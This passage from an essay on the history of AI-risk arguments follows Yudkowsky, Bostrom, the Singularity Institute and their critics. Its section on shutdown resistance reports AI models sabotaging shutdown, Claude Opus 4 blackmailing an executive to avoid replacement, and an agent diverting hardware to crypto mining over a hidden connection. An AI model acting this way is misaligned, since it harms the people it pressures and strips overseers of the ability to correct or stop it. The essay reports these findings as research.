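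This is a reasonable point about what counts as irrational, but it matters less for predicting what a planning machine will do. At a minute to noon, the machine's goal is still to produce digits of pi. If it predicts the results of changing its goal the same way it predicts the results of anything else, it will predict that the change leads to fewer digits and reject it. Bostrom's 2003 argument was about that decision. The criticism does apply to a machine that drifts from one goal to another without comparing the results.

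In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Christian Tarsney accepted that the instrumental convergence thesis has some truth but doubted how much it predicts. Without knowing an agent's goals, one often can't say which option gives it more power. For example, a boat is more useful to a machine whose goal is to catch fish, while a laboratory is more useful to one whose goal is to make medicines. This is less of a problem for an agent with a good chance of controlling nearly everything, because it could have both the boat and the laboratory. The thesis may therefore predict the behavior of a superintelligence better than that of earlier machines.

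A more popular objection is that the thesis treats AIs like living things. Human Progress' *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren't* argues that properly designed AIs have conditional goals under outside control, so they need not develop ambitions to survive or dominate. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, an essay forwarded to the Extropolis mailing list, argues that living things preserve themselves because every one of their ancestors had to survive to reproduce, and that training doesn't select AIs this way.

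That is a good argument against expecting an AI to value survival for its own sake, but it does not refute the instrumental argument, which Yudkowsky and den Otter discussed in 1999 without relying on evolution. The point about conditional goals is stronger. Staying on does little for a model that answers a question and stops, but it does more for a model working on a long task. Such a model could infer in each new task that a shutdown would prevent it from finishing, even if it remembered nothing from the last one.

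### Models that resist shutdown

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested this in 2025. It gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction to allow it, and still did so in 7 of 100 when explicitly told to allow it. In later tests, xAI's Grok 4 resisted shutdown in more than 90 per cent of runs.

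Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models had resisted shutdown because their instructions were confusing. The models had to finish the problems and also allow a shutdown that would prevent them from finishing. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda stated that the shutdown took priority, o3 and two other models complied every time. This suggests that those models had resisted in order to give users the answers they seemed to want. A model trying to finish for its own reasons would have had no cause to stop when the instructions became clearer.

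Palisade replied that some models still resisted shutdown under clearer instructions. It also found more resistance when it told models that they would never run again. This increase is hard to explain as a means of finishing the problems, because a shutdown leaves them unfinished either way.

Anthropic found something similar in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers put models in charge of an invented company's e-mail, which revealed that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the executive in 96 per cent of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to prevent the replacement, so this figure does not estimate how often models would resort to blackmail in ordinary use.

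Some models resorted to blackmail even when the e-mails stated that the replacement would have the same goal. By Yudkowsky's 1999 reasoning, an agent that cared only about its goal would have had no reason to object. The models may have been imitating how people, or machines in fiction, react to a threat of death. Whether the resistance was instrumental or imitated matters for forecasts, because better planning should make instrumental resistance more common, whereas developers might be able to train away an imitation.

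There is less evidence about resources. At the end of 2025, a team working with Alibaba reported that an AI agent had diverted some of its training hardware to mining cryptocurrency and opened a hidden connection to an outside computer. Nobody had asked it to do either, and the team described both as side effects of reinforcement learning. Money and computing power are useful for almost any goal, so the incident fits the thesis. But it doesn't show that the agent had a plan for the money. The agent may only have been repeating something people often do with spare processors.

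## Why the arguments changed: reasons, institutions and people

In 1998 Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to discover the true morality and act on it. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), he saw the danger in goals that only resemble what people want, and ruled out the idea that AIs would come to resent us. Clemmensen had already described lethal indifference on the Extropians list in 1996, so this change did not require a new idea. His remark was one among many at the time, but ten years later the idea was central to the best-known writing on the subject.

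The arguments may have changed because better ones persuaded people, or because the Singularity Institute needed a problem that its own work could solve. Or perhaps few people changed their minds, and those who stressed the design of goals were the ones who kept writing.

### Yudkowsky's change of mind

If better arguments won, people should have changed their minds after hearing them and be able to say which ones persuaded them. Yudkowsky gave such an account in September 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog Hanson had started two years earlier.

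In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he went back to his argument that the possibility of life being meaningless "cancels out". He had thought of value as a kind of substance, so he gave a meaningless life a value of zero. But the argument works equally well if every outcome is worth 100, because choices still make no difference. He had also assumed, without noticing, that a moral truth would compel any mind that understood it. Because he thought he had dealt with the meaningless case, he saw no need to define "intelligence" or "meaning" rigorously.

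*That Tiny Note of Discord* traces Yudkowsky's doubts to what he called a small question, which arose in 2000. Might some people prefer that an AI not kill them, even if life is meaningless? By his own premises, ignoring this preference would not be wrong. But people who held it would have a motive to oppose his project, and he thought fighting over superintelligence would be unbearably stupid. He also thought of Brian Atkins, who was funding the Singularity Institute and would probably prefer not to die. So Yudkowsky set out to design a fallback morality that programmers could write into an AI in case it found none by itself. He recalled that this was the first time he had to think about the details.

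In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Eliezer Yudkowsky traced his final break with his earlier views to a science fiction story he was trying to write, about a physical effect that forces a particular outcome without any thought. He had previously compared human intelligence only with natural selection. The third case led him to ask what all three had in common, and he decided that each narrows the range of possible futures. He called anything that does this an optimization process. An AI of this kind, like Bostrom's RatioBot, would steer towards whatever its goals ranked highest. He now saw that his 1997 design would have wiped out humanity for nothing, turning everything within its reach into general-purpose tools such as "computers without programs to run".

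Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, dated this realisation to late 2002. He warned that he remembered the order and even the year of these events poorly, that he couldn't stand reading his old writing, and that people who had been there had already corrected him once. One commenter remembered most of the change happening about a year earlier. These recollections can be checked against the dated posts and publications.

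| Date | What Yudkowsky wrote at the time | What he recalled in 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| December 1998 | Superintelligences will follow the true morality, if there is one | He had believed this since 1997 |
| September 2000 | An AI should keep its programmers' "initial suggestions" until it finds something better | He had begun work on a fallback morality |
| June 2001 | An AI might take human bodies for computing material | He saw Friendly AI as something to do "just to be sure" |
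| March 2003 | One class of "hostile AIs" would make paperclips without end | He had understood the danger a few months before |

The posts support his order of events, but his June 2001 book is closer to his later views than he remembered, so the commenter may be partly right. The change was probably more gradual than "awakening" suggests. According to a summary of *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, another post in the series, treating Friendly AI as a contingency plan gave him a line of retreat, which let him reconsider his views slowly.

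The difficulty for this explanation is that Yudkowsky had heard the argument he later accepted years earlier. Bostrom told him in December 1998 that a mind may recognise the good without being moved by it, and showed him RatioBot in March 1999. Yudkowsky rejected both, and he doesn't mention Bostrom in his accounts of 1997, 2000 and 2002. Evidently it took two years of trying to specify an AI's goals to convince him. Bostrom is a better example of someone persuaded by arguments, since he reached this view before either man had an institute.

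A commenter called Roko disputed Yudkowsky's insight. He argued that some minds are not optimization processes, and said he had seen no evidence that minds become more like them as they modify themselves. His counterexample was a program that endlessly switches the world between two states, so it can't be trying to reach either one. Another commenter replied that it might be maximising the switching. Roko answered that if a whole history can count as the goal, then every possible agent is maximising something. In that case, calling an AI a maximiser doesn't help predict what it will do. Yudkowsky agreed that humans are not maximisers of this kind, but wrote that "the insight is the insight". The insight doesn't show, though, that the AIs companies build will be single-minded planners.

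### An institute with a problem to solve

Brian Atkins, Sabine Stoeckel (later Sabine Atkins) and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000, according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Institute became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI said its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. MIRI said it turned to the problem of giving AI the right goals around 2003.

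Yudkowsky had proposed such an institute that January in *The Plan to Singularity*. He expected it to start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen people, with most of the money eventually coming from Silicon Valley millionaires. Volunteers around the world would help write the AI. After the institute was founded, he added a note that a private research team would build the AI instead.

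If any superintelligence would be moral, only speed mattered, and a donor who wanted one soon could support a larger laboratory instead of the Institute. But if the outcome depended on how designers set its goals, a small group could do valuable work that the large laboratories were neglecting. The Institute's members therefore had a reason to argue that the outcome depended on design. This meant rejecting both Yudkowsky's old belief that superintelligence would turn out well whatever its makers intended and Leitl's belief that nobody knew how to make one friendly.

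If the Institute's needs explain the change, the emphasis on design should have followed its founding and served its interests. The timing fits well, since Yudkowsky wrote about "initial suggestions" six weeks after the founding and released a first version of *Creating Friendly AI* ten days after the Institute began to accept donations on 8 April 2001. His thoughts about Atkins also connect the funding directly with the argument. He said that someone who helps you out of altruism should not come to regret it, but he didn't say that Atkins had asked for a fallback morality.

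Burden and colleagues concluded that it is unclear exactly when the Institute stopped trying to speed up AI. On its tax forms for 2000 to 2006, the Institute said its purpose was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". This seems to conflict with MIRI's recollection that it turned to the problem around 2003. One possible explanation is that the wording for 2000 dates from 2001, since charities fill in these forms after the year has ended. The founders could also have wanted to build AI quickly and make it Friendly at the same time.

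The Institute's interests explain the events of late 2002 less well. It had raised money to build an AI, and Yudkowsky now had to say that he didn't know how to do it safely. He wrote that when people in this field admit they aren't ready to write code, their status drops "like a depleted uranium balloon". In 2003 the Institute cancelled Flare, the programming language it had been developing for its AI. That April he told SL4 that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", whom he hoped to attract by writing a book about rationality.

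A cynic could reply that an unsolved problem can bring in donations for longer than a product can. The investor Peter Thiel did match $100,000 of donations in the winter of 2005–06, but nobody could have counted on that in 2002. An organisation concerned only with keeping its donors would also have had little reason to say as bluntly as MIRI's leaders did at the end of 2020 that its main research programme of the previous three years had "largely failed".

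Yudkowsky thought his motives for starting work on the fallback morality didn't matter, because the work taught him the same things regardless. If so, the Institute may have led him to study the problem, but his conclusions may have come from the arguments. However, he wrote that he was telling the story because of would-be AI builders who had clever reasons not to think about Friendly AI. He was still working for the Institute, and the story of his conversion was also an argument for its work.

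### Who kept writing

A view can become more common among writers without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 10 of 100 subscribers in 1998 thought that everything depended on an AI's design, and the same 10 still thought so in 2008. If all 10 went on to write papers and blogs but only 5 of the other 90 did, two-thirds of the writers in 2008 would hold this view, up from a tenth of the subscribers.

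Yudkowsky founded SL4, wrote for *Overcoming Bias*, and used his posts there to start LessWrong in February 2009. The Institute described LessWrong as a "key venue" for recruitment, and many of the Institute's visiting fellows had first heard of it there. According to *The Misfit Prodigy*, the technology entrepreneur James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, and a small part of this paid for Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at the university. Sandberg and Drexler, both Extropians, were among Bostrom's early recruits. Burden and colleagues' academic history tells the story of this period mainly through Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

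Selection explains why later readers know these two men better than Clemmensen or den Otter, but not what the two came to believe. Yudkowsky was already a prolific poster when he held the opposite view, so his persistence would have spread that view just as well if he had kept it. Some who stayed also disagreed with him. Hanson ran the blog where Yudkowsky wrote, and Goertzel became the Institute's director of research in 2007.

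To measure the effect, someone would have to sort each year's posters by opinion and check whether individuals changed their views or just stopped posting. The threads that later readers have picked out are too few for this.

### Those who stayed unconvinced

Hanson was still unpersuaded ten years after his first exchanges with Yudkowsky about explosive growth. The two debated the subject at length on *Overcoming Bias* in late 2008, in posts that MIRI later published as a book. Each wrote a concluding piece, and Hanson called his "What Core Argument?"

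Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected in the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss something important. He also expected a solution to take longer than building the first powerful AI, so a group that insisted on solving it first would lose the race. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness could not be a separate part added to an AI: "'Do the right thing' is not a module, it is the AI." Legg replied that this only made the Institute's task harder than everyone else's. So far he has been right about the order, since companies have built very capable AIs while methods for controlling their goals remain imperfect.

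Goertzel (2010) made a more fundamental complaint in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*. He accepted that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence, but rejected the much stronger claim that an AI without a provably Friendly design would very likely end humanity, which he called the Scary Idea. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had "not yet seen a clear logical argument" for this claim anywhere, so he had to construct one himself.

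In Goertzel's version of the argument, somebody builds an advanced AI without a provably Friendly design, and it probably undergoes a hard takeoff. Most possible designs for a superintelligence don't fit complex and fragile human values well enough to keep people around, so the resulting one probably doesn't either. Goertzel thought the argument made sense given its premises, but he didn't accept them.

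Even someone who accepts that both steps are probable should not conclude that catastrophe is nearly certain. If "probably" means 70 per cent at each step, the chance of both is 0.7 × 0.7 = 49 per cent. For catastrophe to be 95 per cent likely, each step would need a probability of about 97.5 per cent. Nothing in the posts from 1996 to 2004 comes close to justifying such figures.

Goertzel had a stake in the matter, because he was trying to build a general AI and the Scary Idea implied that he should stop. But he also knew the Institute well. It had helped to fund his OpenCog project in 2008, and he stepped down as the Institute's research director in 2010, the year he published the complaint. He had heard the arguments at close range and was still not persuaded. Similarly, Hibbard admitted an error in his own design in 2012 but never accepted the objection about smiling faces.

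The complaint was fair when he made it. Omohundro had written about AI drives and Yudkowsky about goals that fail to capture what their designers intended, but readers had to assemble the whole case from separate papers and many blog posts. Two years later Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell still did not plan to recommend the Institute to donors, as he explained in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published a book-length case, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title states the Scary Idea plainly.

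### Many minds or one movement

Muehlhauser concluded from his timeline that the ideas developed gradually over many decades as they passed from person to person. He thought that showing how many people were involved could reduce undeserved hero worship. The posts support his conclusion, since Clemmensen, den Otter, Bostrom and others all contributed parts of the argument that people now associate with Yudkowsky. Muehlhauser was the Institute's executive director when he published the timeline, so he too was writing about a history in which he was a participant.

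Other writers trace the ideas to a single movement. Dale Carrico, a teacher of rhetoric, argued on his blog Amor Mundi (2007) that transhumanists had taken God's omniscience and made it sound achievable by calling it "superintelligence". In 2024 the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres grouped transhumanism, Extropianism, effective altruism and four related movements under the acronym TESCREAL. They traced these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and argued that their ideals drive the race to build general AI. The science journalist Adam Becker, in his 2025 book *More Everything Forever*, treated hopes of an AI paradise and fears of an AI apocalypse as products of the same faith in technology.

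AI safety did have personal connections to transhumanism. Rice's *Timeline of AI safety* describes 2000 to 2012 as a period of "close connections with transhumanism". Bostrom co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and his Oxford institute at first worked mainly on the ethics of human enhancement.

In 2023, James Hughes, a sociologist and transhumanist, and Eli Sennesh objected that an early form of the TESCREAL argument lumps together movements with very different politics and treats them as something like a conspiracy. Another difficulty for the argument is that people outside the movement had similar worries. Good, for example, gave his warning in 1959, decades before the Extropians existed.

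Transhumanist ideology also explains the early optimism better than the later fear. Yudkowsky gave two accounts of its influence on him. In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* he denied that a love of technology was his ultimate flaw and blamed a lack of rigour. Eleven days later, in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he wrote that his upbringing in "technophilia" had left him believing that the future was indestructible, and that he lost this belief when he saw his mistake. On the second account, he came to fear AI by losing some of his faith in technology.

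Becker's point still holds, because Yudkowsky expected superintelligence to arrive within decades and to have almost unlimited power both when he was hopeful about it and after he came to fear it. Hanson and Finney questioned parts of this on the list, but most of the debate was about what goals such a machine would have.

### What an origin can show

Rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. Suppose a villager with a grudge against the water company warns that its new dam will flood the valley. His grudge is a good reason to trust him less if he only says he is sure, but it is irrelevant if he gives the heights of the dam and the lowest house, because anyone can compare them.

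Readers can judge Yudkowsky's idea of an optimization process for themselves, so it doesn't matter that it came from an unfinished science fiction story. His confidence that catastrophe is nearly certain is harder for them to judge. Goertzel complained that nobody had set out the whole argument. Until someone did, people had to take some of it on trust, and it was reasonable for them to ask about Yudkowsky's motives and record. People were still arguing about this in June 2022, when *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its author later wrote that he should have either dropped his overall claim about how far to defer to Yudkowsky or defended it more explicitly.

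An idea's origin can also suggest which questions its authors neglected. The villager may have measured the water only where it threatened his own house, and never asked whether the farms below the dam would run dry. His warning could be correct but omit most of what people in the valley need to know.

Participants on the lists neglected politics. Yudkowsky recalled that in 2000 he already thought it "wiser to think technologically than politically", and that he liked his theory of morality partly because it left nobody with a legitimate reason to fight over superintelligence. Kling had asked in 1999 which companies would build the machines, and Hibbard asked in 2003 who would define "good" for them. People who worried mainly about technical mistakes gave neither question much of an answer. Gebru and Torres make a related complaint about the present, that speculation about future machines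 draws attention away from people harmed by existing systems.

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky treated government mainly as a source of interference. He wanted supporters to oppose AI regulation, or evade it if it passed, and thought the project might have to move to Australia or even China. MIRI made policy its top priority in 2023, after losing most of its hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time. It now wants the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI.
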